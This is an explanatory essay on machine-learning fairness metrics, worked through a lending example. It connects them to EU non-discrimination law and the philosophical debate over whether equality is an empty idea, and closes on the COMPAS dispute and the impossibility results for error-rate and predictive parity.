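# Why fairness metrics in machine learning need an account of what should be equal

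## What fairness metrics measure and why critics call them empty

Banks, employers, hospitals and government agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a visit from an inspector. A fairness metric is a number or a condition that shows how far such a model departs from equality in some stated respect. One metric compares the shares of men and women whom a model recommends for a job, and another compares how often the model is wrong about each group. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, and a model can satisfy one and fail another.

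Some critics argue that a demand for equality settles nothing until somebody makes a separate moral judgment about what should be equal, and among whom, so the problem arises before anyone picks a metric. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, gave the clearest statement of this emptiness claim for machine learning in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023). They took the idea from the legal scholar Peter Westen, who had argued in 1982 that equality in law is an empty idea.

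### From data to a decision

A bank that wants to predict repayment starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, such as income and credit history, and an outcome, either repayment or default. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the features with the outcome and produces a model. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, estimating their chance of repaying. The bank then sets a threshold, approves the applicants who score above it and rejects the rest.

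Where a lender should put the threshold depends on what its mistakes cost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that a lender who only wants to minimize mistakes should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan should set the threshold higher. So far, the calculation includes only the lender's interests, not the applicants'.

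The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, here the share that would repay. Since no model predicts perfectly, the bank will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an applicant whom the bank approves and who would default. A false negative is an applicant whom the bank rejects and who would have repaid. (Many lenders set their models to predict default, and then "positive" means default and the two names change places. The textbook warns that this often causes confusion.)

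The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people without the outcome, which here means all applicants who would default, approved or not. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of applicants who would repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry incorrectly defines the false positive rate by dividing by everyone whom the model predicts to have the trait. That calculation gives the false discovery rate, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, lists separately from the false positive rate.

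### A lending example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. The bank's model sorts them as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 14 |
| Would default, rejected | 32 | 56 |

An applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in either group (48 of 60, and 24 of 30). An applicant who would default has a 20% chance in either group (8 of 40, and 14 of 70). The false positive and false negative rates are therefore both 20% in each group. This equality of error rates across groups is called equalized odds. The model also correctly classifies 80 of the 100 people in each group.

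But the bank approves 56% of group A and only 38% of group B. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive the favorable decision, so the model fails it by 18 percentage points. The gap arises because the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and the share of repayers is twice as high in group A.

It also fails predictive parity, which requires that, among people given the same prediction, the same share of each group has the recorded outcome. Of the people the bank approves, 86% repay in group A (48 of 56) and 63% in group B (24 of 38). Of the people it rejects, 27% would have repaid in group A (12 of 44) and 10% in group B (6 of 62). Many authors use the term only for the comparison among approved people, and under that definition predictive parity still fails here. With base rates this far apart, no imperfect model could meet both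 equalized odds and predictive parity.

It would be wrong to calculate the false positive rate by dividing the false positives by the number of approved applicants. This gives 14% for group A and 37% for group B, so the model would appear to fail equalized odds. But those figures are just 100% minus 86% and 63%. Half of equalized odds would then restate predictive parity, and the contrast between the two metrics, which the encyclopedia entry sets out to explain, would largely disappear.

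*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* connects equal error rates with the perspective of the people the model evaluates, and predictive parity with that of the decision-maker. An applicant in group B who would repay can fairly say that her chance of approval is as good as that of a similar applicant in group A. A loan officer can't tell in advance which applicants would repay, but he can see that more than a third of the approved loans in group B go bad.

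Approval rates are also easier to measure than error rates. Anyone with the list of decisions can calculate approval rates, but a bank can estimate its error rates only by guessing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The table includes those outcomes, but no bank has them, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay or default on that loan. This is one reason why people outside an institution often know about gaps in decisions but nothing about gaps in errors.

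After choosing a metric, an auditor still has to decide how to express the gap between groups. The textbook chapter gives two options, the difference between the groups' rates or their ratio. For the bank, the difference is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 0.68, so the gap looks large either way. If a bank approved 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference would be only one point, but the ratio would be 0.5. An auditor who tolerates differences of up to five points would pass that bank, while one who requires a ratio of at least 0.8 would not.

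### The form that the group metrics share

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, showed that the standard group metrics are all cases of one equation. In a simplified notation it reads:

E(Q | J = j, group A) = E(Q | J = j, group B)

E stands for the average, and the bar means "among people for whom". Q is some quantity, usually a benefit or a harm. J is a justifying factor, a characteristic that is allowed to explain a difference in treatment between groups. The equation therefore means that among people with the same value of J, the average of Q is the same in each group. Baumann and colleagues call Q the utility of the people affected and J the "claim differentiator". *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) takes a closely related principle, with "benefit" in place of Q and "justifier" in place of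 J, and turns it into a step-by-step procedure. Wilms and Heitz still build on the equation in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026).

To get a particular metric, one fills in Q and J.

| Metric | Q | J | Lending example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Whether the bank approves | None | 56% and 38%: fails |
| Conditional demographic parity | Whether the bank approves | A stated factor, such as income band | Depends on the factor |
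| Equalized odds | Whether the bank approves | The recorded outcome | 80% and 80%, 20% and 20%: holds |
| Equal opportunity | Whether the bank approves | The recorded outcome, for repayers only | 80% and 80%: holds |
| Predictive parity | Whether the applicant repays | The decision | 86% and 63%, 27% and 10%: fails |
| Calibration within groups | Whether the applicant repays | The score | Needs the scores |

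*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, for cases where only the people with the favorable outcome, here those who repay, have a complaint if the model errs. Calibration within groups means that in every group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the recorded outcome, and likewise for every other score.

The first four rows have the same Q and differ only in J. Someone who defends the bank by quoting 80% and 80% agrees on every number in the table with someone who attacks it by quoting 56% and 38%. They disagree about what justifies approving fewer people from group B. The defender accepts repayment as a good reason, while the critic accepts no reason.

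Weerts and colleagues explain what each side has to believe. Someone may refuse to let the recorded outcome justify a gap for a factual or a moral reason. The records may measure repayment badly, and worse for group B, or they may be accurate but reflect a historical injustice that the bank ought not to carry forward. For instance, whether people can repay depends a good deal on the terms of the loan, so a history of more expensive credit for group B could by itself have lowered that group's base rate. When the decision hands out a benefit, equalized odds rests on the opposite assumption, that the status quo is acceptable.

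Conditional demographic parity leaves the choice of J to whoever runs the test. The textbook points out that this choice determines whether an auditor detects discrimination, and gives the example of an employer who sets needlessly high educational requirements because fewer people in one group meet them. An auditor who compares only applicants with equal education will find nothing wrong.

Q also contains assumptions. In the first four rows, every approval counts as one unit of benefit, whoever receives it. Baumann and colleagues criticize the use of equal opportunity in lending on this point. It assumes that a loan is worth the same to each person, that people who would default have no claim worth considering, and that equal approval rates among repayers are desirable even if both groups end up worse off. In the example, suppose a loan is worth +1 to someone who repays it and −1 to someone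 who defaults, whose credit record then suffers, and a rejection is worth 0. The average applicant gains 0.40 in group A and 0.10 in group B. If a default does twice as much harm, the figures become 0.32 and −0.04. The model still satisfies equalized odds, but group B would be better off on average with no loans.

The equation fits predictive parity and calibration mathematically, with Q as repayment and J as the decision or the score, but the interpretation is less natural. The bank doesn't hand out repayment, and it would be odd to think that a person deserves to repay because the bank gave her a high score. Weerts and colleagues concede that one cannot easily read calibration as a way of distributing benefits and burdens, and that it has more to do with beliefs about people. Calibration within groups also requires slightly more than equality. If half of the people with a score of 0.7 repay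 in each group, the groups are equal but the score is still wrong. The textbook proves that relabeling the scores (here, writing 0.5 in place of 0.7) is enough to meet this extra requirement, so it is a small one.

Two other metrics also require a kind of equality, but for individuals instead of group averages. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar decisions. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would be the same if that person had belonged to another group.

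### The argument in three premises

With these definitions in place, the argument of Weerts and colleagues comes down to three premises.

1. Fairness metrics all demand equality of some kind.
2. A demand for equality does not, on its own, settle what should be equal.
3. Choosing a metric therefore raises the question that non-discrimination law asks: "equal to what?"

Researchers with quite different purposes describe fairness metrics as requiring equality. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) reduces all the group metrics to the equality of some specified probability across groups, and adds that the machine-learning literature has not systematically connected those probabilities with philosophical ideas of justice. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) distinguishes the metrics by the kind of equality they measure. But not every metric or account of fairness requires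 equality. Baumann and colleagues also describe metrics that consider the position of the worst-off group or set a minimum for everyone, and some philosophers hold that a model can be unfair to a person simply because it is inaccurate, however it treats others. Wilms and Heitz call the equality-based criteria the most common kind, and the argument probably needs no stronger claim.

The maxim "treat like cases alike" is a good test of the claim that equality leaves the matter open, since almost everybody accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that the maxim can support either equalized odds or predictive parity. If it means that two people who would both repay should have the same chance of a loan, the bank passes, but if it means that two people whom the bank approves should be equally likely to repay, the bank fails. Nothing in the maxim favors either reading. *Rethinking Fairness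 Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for the point that the maxim is empty until somebody specifies which similarities and differences are relevant.

More specific slogans have the same problem. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), liberal philosophers used "equal treatment" to mean treating individuals equally whatever the outcomes, while machine learning researchers have often taken it to mean equal outcomes and expressed it as demographic parity.

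A metric that critics call empty can still give a definite verdict. Demographic parity gives the bank one, because whoever selected it has already filled in Q and J. Weerts and colleagues object that people usually make these choices without stating or defending them. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who infers that a model is fair just because it meets some metric. It has much less force against someone who first argues that, say, repayment is the right justifying factor for loans, and then uses equalized odds to check the bank.

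Relating fairness metrics to law requires two terms that recur across EU law, direct and indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, housing and the supply of goods and services, defines both. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A bank that marks down applicants for their ethnic origin discriminates directly. A bank that requires ten years of domestic credit history from everybody may discriminate indirectly, if the rule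 shuts out many more people of one ethnic origin and the bank cannot justify it.

A comparator is the real or hypothetical person or group whose treatment a court compares with the claimant's. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* describes a comparator as someone in materially similar circumstances who differs from the claimant mainly in the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues link the ban on direct discrimination with formal equality, which means treating like cases alike by applying the same rule to everyone. They link the ban on indirect discrimination with substantive equality, which takes account of people's different starting positions and may require treating them differently.

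Weerts and colleagues write only that the choice of a metric comes down to a question that "greatly resembles" the legal one. "What should be equal?" and "equal to what?" are slightly different questions. The first is about Q, while the second is about the comparator, which in the equation is determined mostly by J, since J picks out the people in group A with whom to compare a given person in group B. Grazioso and colleagues draw the same connection from the technical side. They regard the choice of a legitimate conditioning factor as a moral decision that works much as objective justification does in a case of indirect discrimination.

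The parallel is limited because the group metrics describe only the pattern of decisions, whereas a court also considers the bank's grounds for making them. This matters because, as the textbook shows, a bank that wants equal error rates will generally need a different threshold for each group, which is at odds with formal equality. Grazioso and colleagues stress that a statistical disparity neither proves nor rules out discrimination. Under the directive, however, it may help a claimant establish a presumption of discrimination, and if it does, the bank must prove that it did not discriminate.

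The EU's AI Act classes credit assessment as a high-risk use of AI, and it will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and act on what they find. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 has postponed these duties. Grazioso and colleagues give the new date as December 2, 2027, and note that the Act does not specify how to measure bias. That leaves the choice of metric to providers, the bodies that write technical standards, and ultimately the courts that interpret non-discrimination law.

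## The argument that equality is an empty idea

Weerts and colleagues borrow the point that a demand for equality does not settle what should be equal from a debate about American constitutional law. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees every person "the equal protection of the laws". In 1927 the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dismissed arguments from that clause as a last resort, but by 1982 lawyers were using them routinely. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Westen concluded that lawyers and moralists should give up the rhetoric of equality altogether.

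He attacked one principle, "treat likes alike", and its corollary that people who differ should be treated differently. He contrasted this principle with rights, by which he meant every other claim that a person can justly make, whether it comes from law, morality or custom. He argued that any statement about equality can be reduced to a simpler statement about rights.

### From likes to rules

Westen first argued that "alike" must mean "alike in a morally relevant respect", because the two other readings fail. If it meant alike in every respect, the principle would never apply to anybody, since no two people are exactly alike. He thought that only ideal objects such as numbers and geometric figures could be. If it meant alike in some respect or other, the principle would require the same treatment for all people and all things, since they all have something in common.

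But people don't come already sorted into morally relevant kinds. We can call two people alike in this sense only by applying a rule about how to treat anyone with a certain characteristic. Treating them alike then means giving both of them what that rule prescribes. So the principle means that people whom a rule entitles to the same treatment should get that treatment. Westen agreed that this is true, and he thought its circularity explained why the principle had lasted since Aristotle.

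Suppose a bus company lets children under five ride free. Ana and Ben are both four, but Ben is tall for his age, and the driver lets Ana ride free and charges Ben. Ben's mother could complain that the driver treated two like children differently, but she can only know that they are alike because the company goes by age and not by height. Once she knows that, she can just say that Ben rides free because he is under five, without mentioning Ana. If she thinks the company should go by family income instead, "treat likes alike" won't help her either, because the age rule already gives the same treatment to all the children it counts as alike.

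One might object that the driver could also have treated the children alike by charging both. Several philosophers use "equal" this way. In William Frankena's example, which Westen quoted in a later book, a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself acts unjustly but not unequally. Westen rejected this reading as absurd, because "treat likes alike" would then require people to do things they know are wrong. But fairness metrics do work this way. A bank that rejects every applicant satisfies demographic parity. A metric is therefore not a tautology, and it can be the wrong thing to demand.

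Another objection is that equality requires officials to apply rules consistently. Westen answered that applying a rule consistently just means applying it in every case it covers, and the driver who charges Ben has failed to do that regardless of how he treated Ana.

His clearest illustration is a dispute about whether foreign residents should vote. People who want to restrict the vote to citizens can say that they treat likes alike, since every citizen gets a vote and no foreigner does. Their opponents can say the same, since they would give the vote to every resident and refuse it to foreigners who live elsewhere. Because both sides can appeal to the principle, it can't settle the dispute. They have to argue about whether citizenship matters to voting, and agreeing on that would already determine who counts as equal.

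### Equality of what?

In 1979, three years before Westen's article, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a lecture at Stanford University called "Equality of What?". He considered a disabled person who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as someone else. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize total satisfaction, would give the disabled person less money because it produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Someone who wants the two people to be equally satisfied would give the disabled person more. John Rawls's theory of justice compares people's resources, not what they get out of them, so it gives no reason to adjust the amount either way. Sen proposed that people should be equal in certain basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, feed themselves and take part in the life of their community.

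In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen observed that every theory of justice with lasting support demands equality of something. Libertarians oppose redistributing wealth but want everyone to have the same liberties, and utilitarians give the same weight to everyone's satisfaction. People who oppose one kind of equality are usually defending another. Because people's needs and circumstances differ so much, equality in one respect tends to bring inequality in others, as it did for the bank with equal error rates and unequal approval rates.

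*Constitutional Law and Equality*, a chapter in a handbook of legal philosophy, puts a related question before Sen's: who is to be equal to whom? Westen pointed out that the slogan "all human beings are equal" cannot settle whether a fetus, or a patient in an irreversible coma, is owed the respect due to persons, because the dispute is about whether the slogan covers them.

Even when everyone agrees on which groups to compare and in what respect, it may be unclear what counts as equal. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's book *Speaking of Equality*, gives an example using American household incomes. In 1950 the median was $2,592 for Black households and $4,778 for white ones. By 1975 the figures, adjusted for inflation, were $5,452 and $8,860. The gap in dollars had grown by more than half, from $2,186 to $3,408, but the Black median had risen from 54% of the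 white median to 62%. Waldron thinks it makes no sense to ask which measure captures real equality. Someone who fears that the two groups are coming to live very different lives has reason to watch the gap in dollars, while someone who worries about their relative economic power has reason to watch the ratio. The bank's auditor also had to choose between a difference and a ratio.

### Insufficient, superfluous or confusing

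The abstract of Westen's article makes three distinct claims. The first is that equality is insufficient, because a demand for it has no meaning without outside values that determine which people are alike and which treatment is alike. The second is that equality is superfluous, because anyone who has those values can apply them directly. The third is that the language of equality is confusing and leads people into errors of logic.

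Some of these claims could be true and others false. A recipe that leaves out the quantities is insufficient, but it isn't superfluous and need not confuse anybody. Most replies to Westen concede that equality is insufficient but dispute that it is superfluous or confusing.

### Burton: rules are empty too

Burton (1982) argued in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* that if equality is empty, so are the rules that Westen wanted to put in its place. Burton compared a law against hanging a governor in effigy with a law against hanging any person, governors included. The First Amendment forbids laws that restrict freedom of speech, and everyone can see that it protects the person who hangs the effigy and not the one who hangs the governor. But they can't get this from the words alone, because neither act involves speaking and both express an opinion of the governor.

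On this account, people reach the right answer by analogy. Hanging an effigy is more like giving a lecture against the governor's policies, and hanging the governor is more like killing one's spouse. Seeing this requires judging which similarities matter, given the values behind the amendment. So anyone who applies a rule must first decide which cases are alike, and needs values from outside the rule to do it. Burton therefore thought that Westen's method would abolish rules along with equality and leave lawyers with nothing to argue from, so he preferred to reject the method. It reminded him of the logical positivists, early twentieth-century philosophers who dismissed moral statements as meaningless because nobody could verify them by logic or observation.

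Burton is right about many legal rules, and even the bus company's rule has hard cases, such as a child who turns five during the journey. But that rule determines nearly every passenger's fare without further guidance, whereas "treat likes alike" would need further guidance in every case. This is a large difference, even if it is one of degree. Westen also wrote in his original article that some formal concepts are "quite handy", and Burton took him to include rights among them. Westen could therefore admit that rules are empty in some sense and still keep them, on the ground that talk of equality misleads people more. Burton replied, with good reason, that Westen had offered no evidence for this.

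But Burton accepted that equality is insufficient. He wrote that finding grounds for calling cases alike "is no small problem", and that neither equality nor rules remove it. His argument also applies to metrics. A bank that has chosen repayment as its justifying factor still has to decide whether a borrower who paid everything back three months late counts as having repaid.

### Chemerinsky and D'Amato: does unequal treatment need a reason?

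In *In Defense of Equality*, Chemerinsky (1983) argued that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality by itself is insufficient. He thought equality was still necessary, because without it we would have no concept for the idea that treating people differently matters. He added that Westen had not eliminated equality but only hidden it under another label.

This suggests a presumption that we should treat everyone the same unless there is a good reason not to. Westen had rejected any such presumption of equality in a footnote to the original article, as incoherent and at odds with "treat likes alike". He returned to it in *Speaking of Equality*. Waldron reports his argument that the presumption can't follow from "treat likes alike", because people need a presumption only when they don't know who is like whom.

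Waldron illustrates this with four children and a wrecked playroom. The evidence shows that three of them are guilty, and their parent sends them to bed without tea. The evidence about the fourth is mixed. A presumption of equality supports punishing him along with the others, but a presumption of innocence supports letting him off, and the case for presuming innocence gets stronger as the penalty gets more severe. So anyone who relies on the presumption of equality has to explain why it should outweigh other presumptions.

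Westen (1983) defended his position in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, a reply to his critics. He used the line "all men are created equal" from the Declaration of Independence to argue that equality is empty because of what it means, and that people become confused when they neglect that meaning.

Chemerinsky still seems right that many people expect an explanation when they hear of a large gap between men and women or between ethnic groups, partly because they are committed to equality. But a presumption of equality wouldn't settle which metric to use. It would require the bank to explain both the gap in approval rates and the gap in repayment among approved applicants. The bank can't remove every gap in approval and repayment. Suppose that it approved the same share of each group, that approved applicants repaid equally often in both groups, and that rejected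 applicants would have repaid equally often in both. Then the same share of each group would repay if everyone received a loan, but in the example the shares are 60% and 30%.

Anthony D'Amato's *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* (1983) answers Westen with a hypothetical case from D'Amato's constitutional law classes. Westen had presented his position as a matter of logic, so a single counterexample would be enough to refute it, and D'Amato reasoned that if this case contradicts the thesis, others will too. This is a fair way to attack the claim that equality never contributes anything, but it can't show that equality is always enough. A critic of fairness metrics can accept an exception in constitutional law as long as "treat people equally" fails to decide between equalized odds and demographic parity. D'Amato granted that Westen had usefully cleared away much of the rhetoric about equal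 protection. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, was likewise convinced that at least some equal-protection rulings make sense only in light of constitutional values from outside the idea of equality.

### Greenawalt: the second twin

The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt made the best case that equality can itself be a reason to treat someone a certain way. He imagined identical twins with the same background who are equally to blame for the same burglary. The first has already received probation. The judge who must now sentence the second believes both deserved prison. Greenawalt argued that this judge has some reason to give probation anyway, simply because the other twin got it. That reason doesn't come from any rule about the proper punishment for burglary, so if he is right, equality is not superfluous.

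Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, tested the same intuition on a smaller scale. A parent lets Emily have chocolate cake after dinner, then regrets it because of the sugar and fat. Andy, who has the same claim to dessert, now asks for his. Peters accepted that the parent has practical reasons to give in, such as keeping the peace and having the children regard their parent as fair. To remove those reasons, he supposed that Emily has left before Andy comes home and that neither will ever learn what the other ate. He suspected that many people would still feel some reason to give Andy the cake. He thought they were mistaken, because he held that good reasons for equal treatment of this kind lie in its consequences.

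Greenawalt answered, in a passage Peters quotes, that people who are treated worse than their equals often feel wronged even when they got what they deserved. A parent who gives Andy cake just to keep him happy is still responding to that sense of injustice. Greenawalt's answer describes people's feelings accurately, but it doesn't show that those feelings are correct, and the case where nobody finds out remains in dispute.

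Neither side's view bears on whether equality is sufficient. Greenawalt's judge has a reason to give the second twin the same sentence as the first only because he already accepts that the twins are alike in the ways that matter. Greenawalt made them identical so that nobody could doubt this, but loan applicants usually differ in ways that leave it open to doubt.

Greenawalt also distinguished the formal principle, "treat likes alike", from substantive principles of equality, such as "treat siblings equally" or "regard racial differences as irrelevant", which plainly have content. This did not persuade Westen, who regarded such principles as the outside values that fill in the formal one. He thought the list of them was endless, and noted that the political scientist Douglas Rae had counted at least 108 kinds of equality. Much of this dispute is about terminology. Demographic parity is a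 substantive principle in Greenawalt's sense, and he said that such principles are controversial and compete with one another.

### Waldron: equality as a reason for choosing rules

Waldron accepts much of Westen's argument. One of his examples is a police department's minimum height requirement, which excludes more women than men. Defenders can say that the rule treats short men and short women alike, and critics can say that it treats women unequally. On Westen's analysis, which Waldron calls important and clarifying, the real question is whether police officers need to be tall, and appealing to "equality" does not help answer it.

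Waldron's objection concerns how people choose such rules. During the Iraqi missile attacks on Israel in early 1991, the Israeli government gave gas masks to its citizens but not to the inhabitants of the occupied territories, and said that there weren't enough for everyone. Waldron compares rationing rules that give priority to citizens, to emergency workers, or to the people most exposed to danger. The government could apply any of these rules evenly, so the principle "treat likes alike" doesn't determine which one it should use.

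But Waldron thinks that a deeper idea of equality, equal concern for everyone's interests, can help us choose between some of these policies. People who go without masks so that ambulance crews can have them get a better chance of help in an attack. Giving masks to the most exposed can also be justified in a way that takes account of everybody. In Waldron's figures, people with a sealed room at home face a 10% risk of harm and people without one face 50%, and masks for the second group would bring its risk close to that of the first. The citizens-first policy, however, offers non-citizens nothing. Its defenders could say that they considered everybody's interests, but only in the sense that they considered each person and decided not to help some of them.

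Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Westen replied to arguments of this sort that "equal" is redundant in "equal concern", since the phrase means only that everyone has a right to concern. Waldron concedes that this may be true and asks why it should matter. People say "equal" here to deny the old doctrine that some races, or one sex, count for more than others. Westen could express the same conviction in other words, but it would still have consequences.

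That seems right, and it shows that the word "equality" often stands for a real moral position. But equal concern goes well beyond "treat likes alike", because it already includes a judgment about what should be equal (the weight that people's interests receive) and among whom (everyone under the government's rule). This is the kind of separate moral judgment that equality needs, according to the emptiness claim. Equal concern also leaves some choices open. Waldron admits that it rules out the citizens-first policy but gives no ready answer to the choice between ambulance crews and the most exposed. Similarly, defenders of demographic parity and of equalized odds could each claim, with some justification, to be giving the interests of both groups the same weight.

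### Which claim the critics of fairness metrics need

Weerts and colleagues need only the claim that equality is insufficient for choosing a fairness metric. Even if every reply to Westen showed that equality is a useful idea, or that it seldom confuses anyone, "the model should treat people equally" would still not determine which metric to use.

They don't need the claim that equality is superfluous, which is doubtful for metrics. Ben's mother could leave Ana out of her complaint because the rule fixed each child's fare separately. A rejected applicant in group B can't complain that the bank violates demographic parity without referring to other applicants, because nothing in her own file shows that the bank approves a smaller share of her group. Westen recognized rights that depend on comparisons, such as a secured creditor's right to be paid before other creditors, and he could describe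 demographic parity as such a right without using the word "equality". The auditor would still have to calculate and compare both groups' approval rates. Sen made a similar point against those who call equality empty, arguing that equality can be a very exacting demand once somebody has settled what should be equal.

Whether the language of equality confuses people is largely a question of fact, and neither Westen nor his critics collected data on it. But one error he described does seem easy to make with metrics. Waldron reports Westen's observation that people use "unequal" sometimes just to note a difference and sometimes to complain of an injustice, and that they slide from one use to the other. An auditor who reports a disparity has measured a difference, but readers may take it as proof of a wrong.

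Chemerinsky remarked that Westen had proved only the obvious. This concedes the premise of critics of fairness metrics, but it is still awkward for them. If the premise is obvious, their case depends on the further claim that people who choose metrics seldom defend the choice.

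## COMPAS: equal error rates or equal predictive value

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics began in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that many American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that it was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Both sides had their main figures right. Within a year, researchers had proved that no imperfect score could have both equal error rates and equal predictive value when the groups reoffend at different rates.

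### The figures on both sides

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores each defendant from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire on topics such as prior arrests, friends' criminal behavior, employment and housing, but not race. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched the scores with court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and combined medium and high scores as "higher risk". They believed they had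 two years of follow-up for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk label, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

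Northpointe preferred to compare positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended. This was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Both percentages also appear in ProPublica's own analysis, so the two sides agreed on the counts. The gap was somewhat larger for the low-risk label, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive parity has to hold for both labels, COMPAS met it only roughly.

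In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica misdescribed its main finding. It wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. But those are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among those labeled higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the misclassification rate in that group was slightly higher for white defendants.

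ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. When it could not follow people for two full years, it dropped them if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the error rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only from people who did. But it inflates the positive predictive values. If it affected both groups in the same proportion, the correct values would be about 54% and 50%, which are no further apart than the inflated ones.

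### Why the error rates differed

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates follows from Northpointe's defense. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N of the others. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one. Putting these together gives:

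FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The equation then gives false positive rates of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants, which match the rates ProPublica reported.

If positive predictive value is the same in both groups but the base rate of reoffending is not, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be the same. The higher base rate among Black defendants would alone make their false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.4. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants lowers it to 1.9.

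Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust a tool when base rates differ. The table applies each to Black defendants and leaves the figures for white defendants unchanged. It shows only what the equation implies, so COMPAS might not be accurate enough to reach every combination.

| Made equal to the white figures | Result for Black defendants | White figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate of 68% | 48% |
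| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate of 38% | 23% |
| Both error rates | PPV of 70% | 59% |

She thinks that equalizing both error rates may sometimes be best. A court could do this with a different cutoff for each group. The other two adjustments may reduce the disparity among people who don't reoffend but increase it among people who do, or the reverse.

Chouldechova cares about error rates because they affect what happens to defendants after scoring. If a higher-risk label added twelve months to a sentence, then with the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. Among those who would reoffend, the difference would be 2.4 months. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, she found that the odds of a higher-risk label were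 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge.

### When the metrics can hold together

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. The result concerns calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions. The balance conditions require that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend do too. These two conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.

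To prove this, suppose a score is calibrated. Then a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, so (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. So either p is also the same, or x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

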